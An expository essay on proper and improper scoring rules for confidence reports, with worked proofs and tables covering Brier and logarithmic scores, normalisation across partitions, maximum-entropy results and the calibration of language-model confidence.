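# When scoring rules reward false certainty, and when normalisation makes confidence reports calibrated

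## What a confidence score measures and what it rewards

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated confidence and an outcome into a number. Meteorologists use scoring rules to grade rain forecasts, economists use them to draw out people's beliefs, and forecasting tournaments use them to rank entrants. For example, the tournament site Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Researchers now apply the same formulas to the confidence that language models attach to their answers.

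Suppose a forecaster is 60% sure of her answer to a quiz question. The organiser asks how confident she is and will pay her by a formula that depends on the number she states and whether her answer is right. If she only wants the money, the number she should state depends on the formula and need not be 0.6. Under some formulas she does better by stating 0.9 or 1, and her number then reflects what the formula rewards rather than what she believes.

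### Expected scores and proper rules

Write x for her report, S(x,1) for the score if the answer is right and S(x,0) for the score if it is wrong. Higher scores are better here. (Many authors, Waghmare and Ziegel among them, write penalties to be minimised, which comes to the same thing with the sign reversed.) She does not know the outcome when she reports, so she has to weigh the two possible scores by her own probability p that the answer is right. Her expected score is

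p S(x,1) + (1 − p) S(x,0).

A rule is proper if, for every p, no permitted report has a higher expected score than the honest report, x = p. It is strictly proper if, for every p, the honest report has a higher expected score than every other permitted report. It is improper if, for some p, another permitted report has a higher expected score than the honest one.

A scoring rule can be proper without being strictly proper. Suppose a forecaster scores 1 if her report falls on the correct side of one half and 0 otherwise. At p = 0.6, every report from 0.5 upwards has an expected score of 0.6, and every report below 0.5 has an expected score of 0.4. An honest report always has the highest possible expected score, so the rule is proper. But 0.6 and 0.9 earn the same score, so she has no reason to prefer the true number. There are many such rules. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*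 (Dawid and Musio, 2014) shows that virtually any decision problem yields a proper rule if each forecast is scored by the result of the action that would be best if the forecast were true.

The idea came from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier worried about forecasters "playing the system" and proposed the quadratic rule now named after him. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic rule in 1952.

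### Two strictly proper rules, worked through

The Brier score for a single claim is minus the squared difference between the report and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false. So S(x,1) = −(1 − x)² and S(x,0) = −x², and the expected score is

−p(1 − x)² − (1 − p)x².

The derivative of the expected score with respect to x is 2p(1 − x) − 2(1 − p)x, which simplifies to 2(p − x). This is positive when x is below p and negative when x is above it, so the forecaster maximises her expected score only by reporting her true belief, x = p. The expected score can also be written as −p(1 − p) − (x − p)². The first term reflects her uncertainty and doesn't depend on what she reports. The second is the expected loss from reporting x instead of p.

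The two-sided log score pays ln x if the claim is true and ln(1 − x) if it is false. Its expected value is p ln x + (1 − p) ln(1 − x), with derivative p/x − (1 − p)/(1 − x), or (p − x)/(x(1 − x)). For reports strictly between 0 and 1 the denominator is positive, so the sign again depends only on p − x and the single optimum is again x = p. (When p is itself 0 or 1, the best report is that same endpoint.)

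For the forecaster who is 60% sure, the two rules give these figures:

| Rule and report | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, x = 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.36 | −0.24 |
| Brier, x = 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.33 |
| Two-sided log, x = 0.6 | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.67 |
| Two-sided log, x = 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.98 |

If the answer turns out to be right, the exaggerated report scores higher under both rules, so a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecaster was honest or wise. Exaggeration lowers her expected score because she loses more in the 40% of cases in which she is wrong than she gains in the other 60%. The rules differ in how steeply they penalise it. At p = 0.6, a report of 1 has an expected Brier score of −0.40, while its expected two-sided log score is minus infinity.

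Plotting expected score against belief shows why both rules work. For a fixed report, the expected score is a straight line in the belief p. Under the Brier score, the line for a report of x = 0.6 runs from −0.36 at p = 0 to −0.16 at p = 1. The best attainable expected score, −p(1 − p), is a curve that sags in the middle. The line touches this curve at p = 0.6 and lies below it everywhere else. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) prove the general result in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Under a mild regularity condition, a rule is strictly proper exactly when the expected score from honest reporting is a strictly convex function of the belief and the expected score for each fixed report is a tangent to that function. Every strictly convex curve therefore gives a strictly proper rule.

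### Which reports the forecaster may make

These definitions all compare the honest report with the other reports a forecaster may give, so changing the allowed reports can change which definitions a rule satisfies. Gneiting and Raftery therefore call a rule proper "relative to" a class of forecasts, and Waghmare and Ziegel warn that a rule may be proper only on a smaller domain than its formula suggests.

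In the statistical literature, a forecaster scored by the logarithmic rule gives a probability to every possible outcome and receives the logarithm of the probability she gave to the one that occurred. This rule is strictly proper, but her probabilities must sum to one, so she can raise one only by lowering others. If someone applies the same formula to confidence numbers that can have any sum, it is no longer proper, and the best report is certainty about every outcome. The two-sided log score avoids this problem because it is the standard rule for two outcomes, with the second outcome's probability set to 1 − x.

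A coarse scale causes a different problem, since the honest number may not be on it. *ConfTuner* (2025), a method for training language models to express confidence in words, addresses this because a model writes a string such as "Confidence: 80%", not a real number. Under its definition, a scoring rule is proper if the string with the lowest expected loss is the one closest to the true probability, so the best string for a probability of 0.667 is "67%". Some rules that are strictly proper on the whole interval from 0 to 1 fail this test. If the scale has only multiples of 0.1 and the true probability is 0.04, the nearest available report is 0, which has the lowest expected loss under the Brier score. Under the two-sided log score, the best report is 0.1, because a report of 0 risks an infinite loss.

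### Several answers at once

Now suppose the question has three possible answers, A, B and C, and exactly one is right. The forecaster believes A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.2. A partition is a set of claims of which exactly one is true. The three answers form a partition, as do the pair "A" and "not A" and the pair "A or B" and "C".

Reports are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability. *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2013), a paper on norms of rational belief, proves that this is equivalent to the reports summing to one over every partition. The main step of the proof is that if the reports on A, B and C sum to one, and the reports on "A or B" and C also sum to one, then the report on "A or B" must equal the sum of the reports on A and B. For this forecaster, the report on "A or B" must therefore be 0.8.

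Reports can sum to one over a single partition and still be incoherent. Someone who reports 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the three answers is incoherent if she then reports 0.9 on "A or B" rather than 0.8. Coherent reports can also be dishonest. Reports of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 satisfy every axiom, provided that the reports on "A or B" and the other combinations match them, but they are not what this forecaster believes. Normalisation, the requirement that reports sum to one, limits what she can say, but the scoring rule has to determine which of the coherent reports she should choose.

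### Three things that go by the name of calibration

Writers who call a confidence report "calibrated" may mean that it matches what the reporter believes, the known chances, or frequencies over a long series. A report can have one of these properties without the others.

A strictly proper rule gives a forecaster reason to report honestly, that is, to state the probability she believes. The p in her expected score is her own probability, so she expects to score best by reporting her beliefs accurately, even if they are foolish.

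*Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle* uses "calibrated" to mean that reports fit the known chances. If an urn holds six red balls and four white ones and the draw is fair, a report on red should be 0.6, however confident the reporter feels. If the evidence only places the chance somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7, any report in that range will do. The paper supports this norm with a betting argument. Someone who repeatedly bets at a fixed rate on events of known chance, against an opponent who can choose the side, is sure to lose money in the long run unless the rate equals the chance. The derivations above also hold when p is the chance, so reports that fit the chances also earn the best average score. A forecaster can fit her reports to the chances only as far as she knows them.

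Frequency calibration is a property of a series of reports, not of a single report. A series is calibrated when a share x of the claims given confidence x is true. Brier's own data include a series of 85 rain forecasts that fell short of this, since it rained after only half of the forecasts that gave rain a probability of 0.8 or more. Nothing suggests that the forecasters were insincere. A strictly proper score penalises honest mistakes of this kind but does not prevent them.

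The opposite case, frequency calibration without honesty, is at least as important for judging language models. A student who knows half the answers in a long true-or-false quiz for certain and tosses a coin for the rest will get about 75% right. If she writes "0.75" beside every answer, she is frequency calibrated, but she hides which answers she knows and which she guessed. Honest reports, 1 for the answers she knows and 0.5 for the guesses, are also frequency calibrated, but they earn a higher Brier score, averaging −0.125 compared with −0.1875 for the constant report.

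Brier made a similar comparison using ten actual forecasts, for occasions on which it rained three times. A constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored −0.21 per claim, and the real forecasts, which varied, scored about −0.095. (Brier's printed figures are 0.42 and 0.19 because he adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" and doesn't make the total negative.) The constant forecast lacks sharpness, Gneiting and Raftery's term for how concentrated the forecasts are. They remark that forecasts taken from the long-run climate record are calibrated by construction but often not sharp.

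The same weakness affects expected calibration error, a standard measure for language models. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model which always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its reports don't help anyone identify the wrong answers. Its calibration error is zero, but its Brier score is −0.21, and an equally accurate model could score better by giving its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones. A low calibration error alone is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence is useful.

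### What counts as a language model's confidence

For a person, the number to score is usually the confidence she states. For a language model, there are at least two numbers that could be scored. Verbalised confidence is what the model writes when a prompt asks how confident it is, such as "I am 80% sure". Token probability is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns internally to each possible next token, the small unit of text it generates. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact string. Researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, so that long answers do not get lower confidence values just because they are long.

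A verbalised confidence is a claim about whether the answer is correct, while a token probability is the chance that the model would produce the answer's exact words after the preceding text. A correct answer can have a low token probability because it could be phrased in many other ways. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that either measure can be well calibrated when the other is not, and that users and downstream software normally receive only the text.

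Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much an answer's token probability depends on the text before it. For each of the 20 combinations of five open models and four question-answering datasets, they used the same answers, verbalised confidence and correctness judgements throughout, and changed only the preceding text. The token probability averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a guess and a probability. In 8 of the 20 combinations, this change reversed whether token probability or verbalised confidence had the lower calibration error, by a margin that statistical noise could not explain.

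Kim and Kang's result makes it hard to treat token probability as the model's real belief, and so to call verbalised confidence honest when the two agree. A belief about one fixed answer should not rise fivefold because the preceding instructions changed. Verbalised confidence has problems too. When Kim and Kang gave the models answers to rate, the confidence they stated barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones. But verbalised confidence is a report in the sense that scoring rules require, so one can score it against the truth without first settling what, if anything, the model believes.

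## Proofs that certainty can be the best report

Suppose the quiz organiser changes the payment so that the forecaster who is 60% sure of her answer receives ln x if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. An organiser could adopt this rule, the truth-only log score, by accident. Under the standard logarithmic rule, she would receive the logarithm of the probability she placed on whatever happened. But if the organiser asks only for her confidence in her own answer, he has no number to put into the formula when that answer is wrong, and he may record a zero.

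Her expected score is

p ln x + (1 − p) × 0 = p ln x.

The derivative is p/x, which is positive for every report x if p is above 0. The expected score therefore rises until x = 1, where it reaches 0.

| Report x | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score at p = 0.6 | Expected score at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.303 | 0 | −1.382 | −0.230 |
| 0.6 | −0.511 | 0 | −0.306 | −0.051 |
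| 0.9 | −0.105 | 0 | −0.063 | −0.011 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a forecaster believes her answer has a probability p = 0.6 of being right, her expected score is −0.306 if she reports 0.6 and 0 if she reports 1. Reporting 1 is still her best choice at p = 0.1, when she thinks her answer is probably wrong.

The same conclusion follows without calculating expected values. A report of 1 scores 0 whether the answer is right or wrong. Any lower report also scores 0 if the answer is wrong, but less than 0 if the answer is right. So certainty never does worse than another report and sometimes does better, whatever she believes.

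The argument also applies to several answers. A forecaster who assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to A, B and C will score −0.69, −1.20 or −1.61 if she reports honestly, depending on which answer is right. If she reports 1 for all three, she scores 0 in every case. In *Updating by minimizing expected inaccuracy*, the philosopher Pettigrew considers what this means for arguments that try to derive the probability axioms from the aim of accuracy. These arguments have to show that incoherent beliefs are less accurate than coherent ones, but under this rule the most accurate beliefs are incoherent. Pettigrew concludes that the rule is a reasonable measure only for someone who already has an independent reason to accept the axioms.

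### Scoring every proposition

Landes and Williamson (2013), in *An Objective Bayesian's bedtime story*, met the problem while looking for a single argument, based on avoiding loss, for several norms of rational belief, including the norm that beliefs should obey the probability axioms. A rule that scores only the reports on A, B and C can't support that norm, because it doesn't constrain the report for "A or B". They therefore scored every proposition built from the possible answers. With three answers there are eight propositions: the answers themselves, the three pairs such as "A or B", the claim that one of the three is right, and the contradiction that none is.

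Write bel(F) for the report on a proposition F and P(F) for its chance. With the sign reversed so that higher is better, their expected score is the sum, over all propositions F, of

P(F) ln bel(F).

This is the expected total of the truth-only log score over all eight propositions, where each proposition that turns out true adds the logarithm of its report. If the chances of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, honest reports score about −1.80. Reporting 1 for every proposition scores 0, which is the highest possible total because no term in the sum can be positive.

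The forecaster who achieves the best expected score reports that she is certain of A, certain that A is false, and certain that none of the possible answers is right. For every proposition with some chance of being true, a report of 1 is strictly better than any lower report. The last proposition is a contradiction and has no chance of being true, so its term is 0 whatever she reports, and a report of 1 is no better or worse than any other.

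### Where the logarithm comes from

Landes and Williamson did not pick the logarithm arbitrarily. They set out four conditions on the loss that a person incurs through her degree of belief in a proposition that turns out to be true:

1. Full belief in the proposition incurs no loss.
2. The loss strictly increases as belief falls from 1 towards 0.
3. The loss depends only on the belief in that proposition, and not on her beliefs in others. This condition is called locality.
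4. Losses add up when the language consists of independent parts.

To illustrate the fourth condition, suppose the forecaster treats a claim about tomorrow's weather and a claim about a football match as unrelated. If she believes the first to degree 0.5 and the second to degree 0.4, she believes that both are true to degree 0.2. The condition requires the loss on the joint claim, if it is true, to equal the sum of the losses on the two separate claims.

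By locality, each loss is a function f of the degree of belief alone, so the condition means that f(0.2) = f(0.5) + f(0.4), and in general that f(xy) = f(x) + f(y). Given the first two conditions, the loss must then be −k ln x, where k is a positive constant that only sets the units.

Together, the four conditions produce a rule that is best satisfied by believing everything, although each condition looks harmless on its own. Additivity does not cause this fault, because it only selects the logarithm from a large family of functions that all share it. For example, the Brier score without its penalty for falsehoods gives −(1 − x)² if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. This rule satisfies the first three conditions but not the fourth, and its expected score, −p(1 − x)², is again highest at x = 1 for every p above 0.

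Landes and Williamson state without proof that the problem affects every local rule of their extended kind that is strictly proper among coherent reports. The main reason is that the forecaster's belief, p, only multiplies the expected payment. Let f(x) now stand for the payment for a true claim reported at x, with nothing paid or charged for a false one. The expected payment is then p f(x), and the same report x maximises it for every p above 0. If the rule pays more for greater confidence in a truth, as one would want, that report is 1.

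### Why locality does the damage

In ordinary forecasting, many people consider locality a virtue. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) explores it as a way to choose among strictly proper rules, which may rank imperfect forecasts differently. Suppose two forecasters each give A a probability of 0.5, and A turns out to be right. The first split the remaining half evenly between B and C, while the second put it all on B. A local rule gives them the same score because both put the same probability on what happened. A quadratic rule gives the first forecaster a higher score because it penalises the sum of the squared errors on all three answers.

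*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that the logarithmic rule is the only proper rule that is local, meaning that the score depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, apart from versions made by adding a constant or multiplying it by a constant. *Heckerthoughts* (2023) adds that this result requires at least three outcomes and certain regularity conditions on the rule. With only two outcomes, every rule is local, because the probability reported for one outcome fixes the probability of the other.

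All of this assumes that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the forecaster who is 60% sure raises her report on her answer from 0.6 to 0.9. This increases the first part of her expected logarithmic score by 0.6 × ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.24. If her reports must sum to one, she also has to lower her report on "my answer is wrong" from 0.4 to 0.1, which reduces the second part by 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.55, so her expected score falls overall. The rule never explicitly penalises confidence in falsehoods, but she is penalised because raising one report forces her to lower the other. If she could report any number on any claim, she would keep the gain of 0.24 and avoid the loss of 0.55.

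So the fault comes from combining locality with unrestricted reports. Restricting the reports removes it, and so does giving up locality and penalising confidence in falsehoods directly. Landes and Williamson restrict the reports by dividing each one by the largest sum that the reports reach over any partition.

The fault comes from the narrow sense of "local" in Landes and Williamson's third condition, and does not extend to a wider sense of the word. Parry, in the *Electronic Journal of Statistics*, calls a rule local if the score depends only on the reports for the outcome that occurred and for outcomes that are in some sense close to it. Under every rule of this kind except the logarithmic one, the score doesn't depend on how the probabilities are normalised, so multiplying all the reports by the same number gains nothing. A report of 1 on each of A, B and C, for example, would score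 the same as a report of one third on each.

### Linear scores and absolute error

Charging for confidence in falsehoods is not sufficient on its own. Consider a rule that pays x if the claim is true and −x if it is false. It looks fair, since confidence earns as much when it is right as it costs when it is wrong, and some benchmarks for language models use scores of this form. The expected score is

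px − (1 − p)x = (2p − 1)x.

For a given belief p, the expected score is a straight line in x, so the best report is at one end of the scale. The best report is 1 when p is above one half, because the line slopes upwards, and 0 when p is below one half, because it slopes downwards. When p is exactly one half, every report has an expected score of 0. The forecaster with p = 0.6 expects to score 0.12 by reporting 0.6 and 0.20 by reporting 1.

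Under the linear rule, if she raises her report by a small amount, she gains that amount if she is right and loses the same amount if she is wrong. At p = 0.6 this increases her expected score, and by just as much at a report of 0.95 as at 0.6, so she never has a reason to stop. For her to stop at her true belief, the gain must shrink relative to the loss as her report x rises, with the two in the ratio 1 − x to x. Both the Brier score and the two-sided log score have this ratio. Per unit of increase, the gain and loss are 2(1 − x) and 2x under the Brier score, and 1/x and 1/(1 − x) under the log score. Under the linear rule the ratio is always one to one, which is correct only at x = 0.5.

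Absolute error has the same defect, though its close resemblance to the Brier score makes this less obvious. The score is minus the distance between the report and the outcome, without squaring, so it is −(1 − x) if the claim is true and −x if it is false. The expected score is

−p(1 − x) − (1 − p)x = −p + (2p − 1)x.

This is the linear rule's expected score minus p, and the forecaster's report does not affect p. So the best report is again 1 when p is above one half and 0 when p is below it. At p = 0.6, an honest report has an expected score of −0.48, while a report of 1 has an expected score of −0.40.

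This follows from a more general result in statistics. Strimmer Lab's lecture notes, *Evaluation*, explain that the best single guess under absolute error is the median of the distribution. If an outcome is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, the median is 1. Under squared error, the best guess is the mean, which is 0.6. Because the Brier score squares the error, the best report is the probability itself rather than 0 or 1.

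*Properization* (2018) shows how to convert improper rules into proper ones. The method finds the best report for someone who holds the stated belief, then scores that report instead of the one she gave. It turns both a linear rule and absolute error into the zero-one rule, which checks only whether the report is on the correct side of one half and so is proper but not strictly proper.

The same paper points out that a scoring rule can fail the graphical test for propriety even when its curve, the expected score under honest reporting, is strictly convex. Absolute error is an example. Its curve is −2p(1 − p), the same as the Brier score's when one adds the squared errors for "true" and "false", as Brier did. But the line for each report must also be tangent to the curve, a requirement that Waggoner (2021), in *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals*, works out in detail. Under absolute error,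 the line for a report of 0.6 crosses the curve at p = 0.6, because the line has a slope of 0.2 there and the curve a slope of 0.4. Just below 0.6 the line is above the curve, so someone who believes 0.55 does better by reporting 0.6 than 0.55 (and better still by reporting 1).

### What a reader can learn from the reports

Truth-only and linear rules both encourage certainty, but they differ in how much a reader can learn from the reports. If forecasters report whatever scores best, a forecaster scored by the truth-only log rule reports 1 both for a claim she thinks 99% likely and for one she thinks 1% likely. Her reports carry no information, and no later correction can recover any.

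Under a linear rule or absolute error, a report of 1 shows that she thinks the claim is more likely true than false, and a report of 0 shows the opposite. That is enough for someone who only has to decide whether to accept the claim and for whom the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. But someone deciding whether to operate on a patient, or whether to check an answer before publishing it, needs to distinguish a belief of 0.51 from one of 0.99, and both produce a report of 1.

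Knowing only which side of 0.5 a belief falls on is less useful when there are several rival answers. If a forecaster believes A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and the organiser scores each report separately by the linear rule, her best report is 0 for all three. Her reports don't show that she favours A, or that she knows one of the three must be right.

Improper rules cause harm even if nobody is trying to exploit them. Suppose three sincere forecasters report on the same 100 claims, each of which has a 60% chance of being true. One forecaster always reports 0.6, another 0.9 and the third 1. Their expected totals under the linear rule are 12, 18 and 20, so the most overconfident forecaster probably comes first. Under the Brier score their expected totals are −24, −33 and −40, which reverses the order.

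*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) raises this concern about the parimutuel gambling score, a rule from seismology, and shows that it is proper only in a specific situation. Under an improper rule, the smallest or largest forecast may have the highest average score, even when another forecast matches the process that generates the earthquakes. Seismologists do not know the true probabilities, so they cannot check the ranking against them.

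### A bonus for sounding confident

Someone can also spoil a proper rule by adding to it. Suppose an employer grades his analysts by the Brier score but likes people who sound sure of themselves, and so gives them an extra wx points, where w is a positive number that measures how much he values confidence. The bonus doesn't depend on whether the analyst is right. Her expected score becomes

−p(1 − x)² − (1 − p)x² + wx.

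The derivative is 2(p − x) + w, which is zero at x = p + w/2. Since a report can't exceed 1, the best report is p + w/2 or 1, whichever is lower.

With p = 0.6 and w = 0.2, the best report is 0.7, so this bonus encourages a modest exaggeration but not a report of certainty. An honest report of 0.6 gets −0.24 from the Brier score and 0.12 from the bonus, a total of −0.12. A report of 0.7 gets −0.25 and 0.14, a total of −0.11. A report of 1 gets −0.40 and 0.20, a total of −0.20.

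The analyst gains only 0.01 by exaggerating here, but any positive bonus, however small, rewards some exaggeration. If she exaggerates by an amount d, her expected Brier score falls by d² while her bonus rises by wd, so she gains whenever d is smaller than w. Under a strictly proper rule, the expected score is flat at its peak, which is the honest report. A small enough exaggeration therefore barely lowers her expected score, and even a slight bonus can outweigh the loss.

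The best reports for a few beliefs compare as follows:

| Belief p | Truth-only log | Linear or absolute error | Brier plus 0.2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bonus does less damage than the other two faults, because an employer who knows w can subtract w/2 from any report below 1 and recover the belief. He can't do so for beliefs of 0.9 and above, which all lead to a report of 1. He also can't recover any lower belief if he doesn't know how strongly his own liking for confidence has affected the grades, which seems more likely in practice. A larger bonus makes 1 the best report for more beliefs, and once w reaches 2, it is the best report for every belief, as under the truth-only log score.

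Giving the bonus only when the analyst is right does not fix the problem. The expected bonus is then wpx and the best report is p + wp/2, which is 0.66 in the example. A fixed reward for a right answer, however, leaves the best report at p, because its expected value does not depend on her stated confidence.

A confidence bonus distorts reports somewhat less under the two-sided log score than under the Brier score. With the same p and w, the best report is about 0.65 instead of 0.7. An analyst with any doubt will report less than 1 however large the bonus, because the penalty for being certain of a falsehood is infinite.

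## Proofs that normalisation restores honest reports, and for which rules

The truth-only log score rewards certainty because a forecaster can raise her confidence in one answer without lowering it in any other. Suppose the organiser now requires her reports on A, B and C to sum to at most one, and she receives the logarithm of her report on whichever answer is right. Her probabilities for the three answers are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and she now maximises her expected score by reporting those numbers.

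### One partition

The proof needs one fact about logarithms: ln t is at most t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. (The line t − 1 touches the curve of the logarithm at t = 1 and lies above it everywhere else.) Write pᵢ for her probability for answer i and xᵢ for her report on it. Her expected score is the sum of pᵢ ln xᵢ, while honest reports would earn the sum of pᵢ ln pᵢ. Over the answers to which she gives some probability, the difference between the two is

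Σ pᵢ ln(xᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢ(xᵢ/pᵢ − 1) = Σ xᵢ − Σ pᵢ ≤ 1 − 1 = 0.

So no permitted report has a higher expected score than the honest one. A report can tie with it only if every ratio xᵢ/pᵢ is 1, which makes it the honest report. (If she thinks some answer has probability 0, her reports on the others already sum to 1, so her report on that answer must be 0.) This is Gibbs' inequality, and it shows that the rule is strictly proper among reports that sum to at most one.

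| Reports on A, B and C | Sum | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (honest) | 1 | −1.030 |
| One third each | 1 | −1.099 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.9 | −1.141 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | −1.263 |
| 1, 1, 1 (no longer permitted) | 3 | 0 |

Reports that sum to less than one also score worse, so the organiser only needs to cap the sum at one, and the forecaster will choose reports that reach the cap.

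The organiser can enforce the limit by rejecting reports that break it, or by accepting any reports and dividing them by their sum. With division, a forecaster who reports 1, 1 and 1 gets the score for one third each, −1.099, and honest reports would have scored better on average. But if she reports 1, 0.6 and 0.4, division turns them into 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and she gets exactly the score her honest reports would get. Only the ratios between her raw numbers then matter, so the organiser has to read her beliefs from the rescaled ones.

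The proof also assumes that one of the listed answers is right. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the right answer isn't listed, in which case the organiser records a score of zero. If she gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16, her best reports are again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Her reports don't affect her score when the right answer is missing, so she does best to divide each probability by 0.8, their sum. The organiser can prevent this by adding "none of these" as a fourth answer and scoring it like the others.

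### Every partition at once

Limiting only her reports on A, B and C leaves her free to report anything on "A or B". Landes and Williamson (2015), in *Justifying Objective Bayesianism on Predicate Languages*, therefore divide every report by the largest sum of reports on any partition. The reports then sum to at most one on every partition and to exactly one on at least one partition.

With three answers there are six partitions. One consists of A, B and C. Three pair an answer with its negation, such as "A" with "B or C". The certain proposition, "A or B or C", is a partition by itself, and it also forms one with the contradiction. If the forecaster reports 1 on all eight propositions, the sum is 3 on the partition of A, B and C, 2 on each partition with two members, and 1 on the certain proposition alone. The organiser therefore divides all her reports by 3, so each becomes one third. Under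 the score that adds up P(F) ln bel(F) over all eight propositions, the division lowers her expected total from 0 to −4.39, compared with −1.80 for an honest forecaster.

A smaller exaggeration also fails. Suppose she reports honestly on everything except "A or B", where she writes 0.9 instead of 0.8. Her reports on "A or B" and C now sum to 1.1, so the organiser divides every report by 1.1. Her report on "A or B" becomes 0.82, slightly above the honest 0.8, but her report on A drops from 0.5 to 0.45 and her report on the certain proposition from 1 to 0.91. Her expected total falls from −1.80 to −2.09. Without normalisation, the exaggeration would have raised her expected total by 0.09, but shrinking all her reports lowers it by 0.38.

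### The weighted score and its proof

Landes and Williamson prove that honesty is the best policy for a whole family of scores, which differ in how much each partition counts. Write P(F) for the chance of a proposition F, B(F) for the normalised report on it, and g(π) for the weight of a partition π, which is zero or positive. With the sign reversed so that higher is better, the expected score is

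Σ g(π) Σ P(F) ln B(F),

where the outer sum runs over all partitions and the inner sum over the propositions in each one. They call g inclusive if every proposition belongs to at least one partition with a positive weight.

If g is inclusive, honest reports are the unique optimum. Within any partition, the chances sum to one and the normalised reports sum to at most one. By Gibbs' inequality, the inner sum is therefore highest only when B(F) = P(F) for every proposition in that partition. Honest reports achieve this on all partitions at once, so no other reports can have a higher total. Any reports that matched the total would have to agree with the chances on every partition that has a positive weight. Those partitions together contain every proposition, so the reports would have to be honest.

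The ordinary logarithmic score puts all its weight on the partition of A, B and C, so it isn't inclusive, and a false report on "A or B" wouldn't change the forecaster's score.

Two choices of g come up often in Landes and Williamson's work. The first gives every partition a weight of 1, and the second gives a weight of 1 to partitions with two members and 0 to the rest. Each proposition belongs to exactly one two-member partition, together with its negation, so the second choice reproduces the sum over all eight propositions. Under normalisation, a forecaster who reports x on a claim can report at most 1 − x on its negation. If the claim is false, she therefore receives at most ln(1 − x) instead of 0, so normalisation turns the truth-only log score into the two-sided log score on each claim.

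Organising the score by partitions doesn't help unless the sums are also limited. If the organiser doesn't rescale, a report of 1 on every proposition still scores 0, whatever the weights. The proof fails at its last inequality, because the reports on A, B and C sum to 3 and the bound on her advantage over honesty becomes 3 − 1 = 2 instead of 0. The philosopher Joyce had suggested that the logarithmic score is strictly proper even for unnormalised beliefs, but *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle* notes that he had in mind a different, non-local logarithmic rule.

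### Does normalisation assume what it should prove?

The same paper introduces normalisation as "just a matter of convention" about the scale for measuring belief. On this view, dividing every belief by 3 is like converting feet to yards. A person who believes everything to the same degree isn't certain of everything, since the number 1 has no meaning until someone fixes the scale.

That is reasonable for beliefs in someone's head, which have no units, but less convincing for a written report. A forecaster who writes "100%" beside three rival answers has made three definite claims, and an organiser who changes each to 33% has replaced them with different claims. Normalisation is then one of the rules for reporting, and the organiser has to announce it before the forecaster reports.

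The argument may also seem circular, because Landes and Williamson want to derive the probability axioms, which amount to requiring that beliefs sum to one on every partition, and by normalising they assume that the sums are at most one. This assumption is much weaker than the axioms. With four possible answers, their conditions permit someone to believe each answer to degree 0.01, each pair to degree 0.5 and each set of three to degree 0.99. An answer and its negation then sum to 1, as do two complementary pairs, but the four separate answers sum to only 0.04. The theorem rules out such beliefs, which normalisation alone allows. So the argument establishes something, although someone who saw no reason to limit the sums would not have to accept its conclusion.

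### When the chances are unknown

So far P has been a single set of probabilities, but a forecaster's evidence usually only narrows the chances down. Let E be the set of chance functions that her evidence leaves open, and assume E is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. Since she can't maximise her expected score without knowing the chances, Landes and Williamson suppose that she looks at the worst case. For each normalised belief function, she finds the lowest expected score over the chance functions in E, then picks the belief function whose lowest expected score is highest.

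Their minimax theorem identifies her choice. For a convex E and an inclusive g, exactly one normalised belief function is best. It is the probability function in E with the greatest g-entropy, defined as

−Σ g(π) Σ P(F) ln P(F).

If E does not contain its boundary, the best function may lie on that boundary, outside E. The g-entropy is minus the expected score of a forecaster who knows the chances and reports them honestly, so it is high when even that forecaster would score badly.

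The proof treats the problem as a game against an opponent who chooses the chance function from E. If the opponent moves first and the forecaster sees the choice, her best reply is to copy it, by strict propriety, so the opponent does most harm by choosing the function with the greatest g-entropy. A general theorem about such games then shows that she can guarantee herself the same score by moving first. Any belief that guarantees this score must do at least as well against the greatest-entropy function as an honest report of that function would, and by strict propriety only the function itself does.

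If the forecaster knows only that the chance of drawing red from the urn of red and white balls is between 0.5 and 0.7, the theorem selects a report of 0.5. Under the two-sided log score, that report has an expected score of −0.69 whatever the chance is. A report of 0.6 has an expected score of −0.63 if the chance is 0.7 but −0.71 if it is 0.5, so its worst case is lower.

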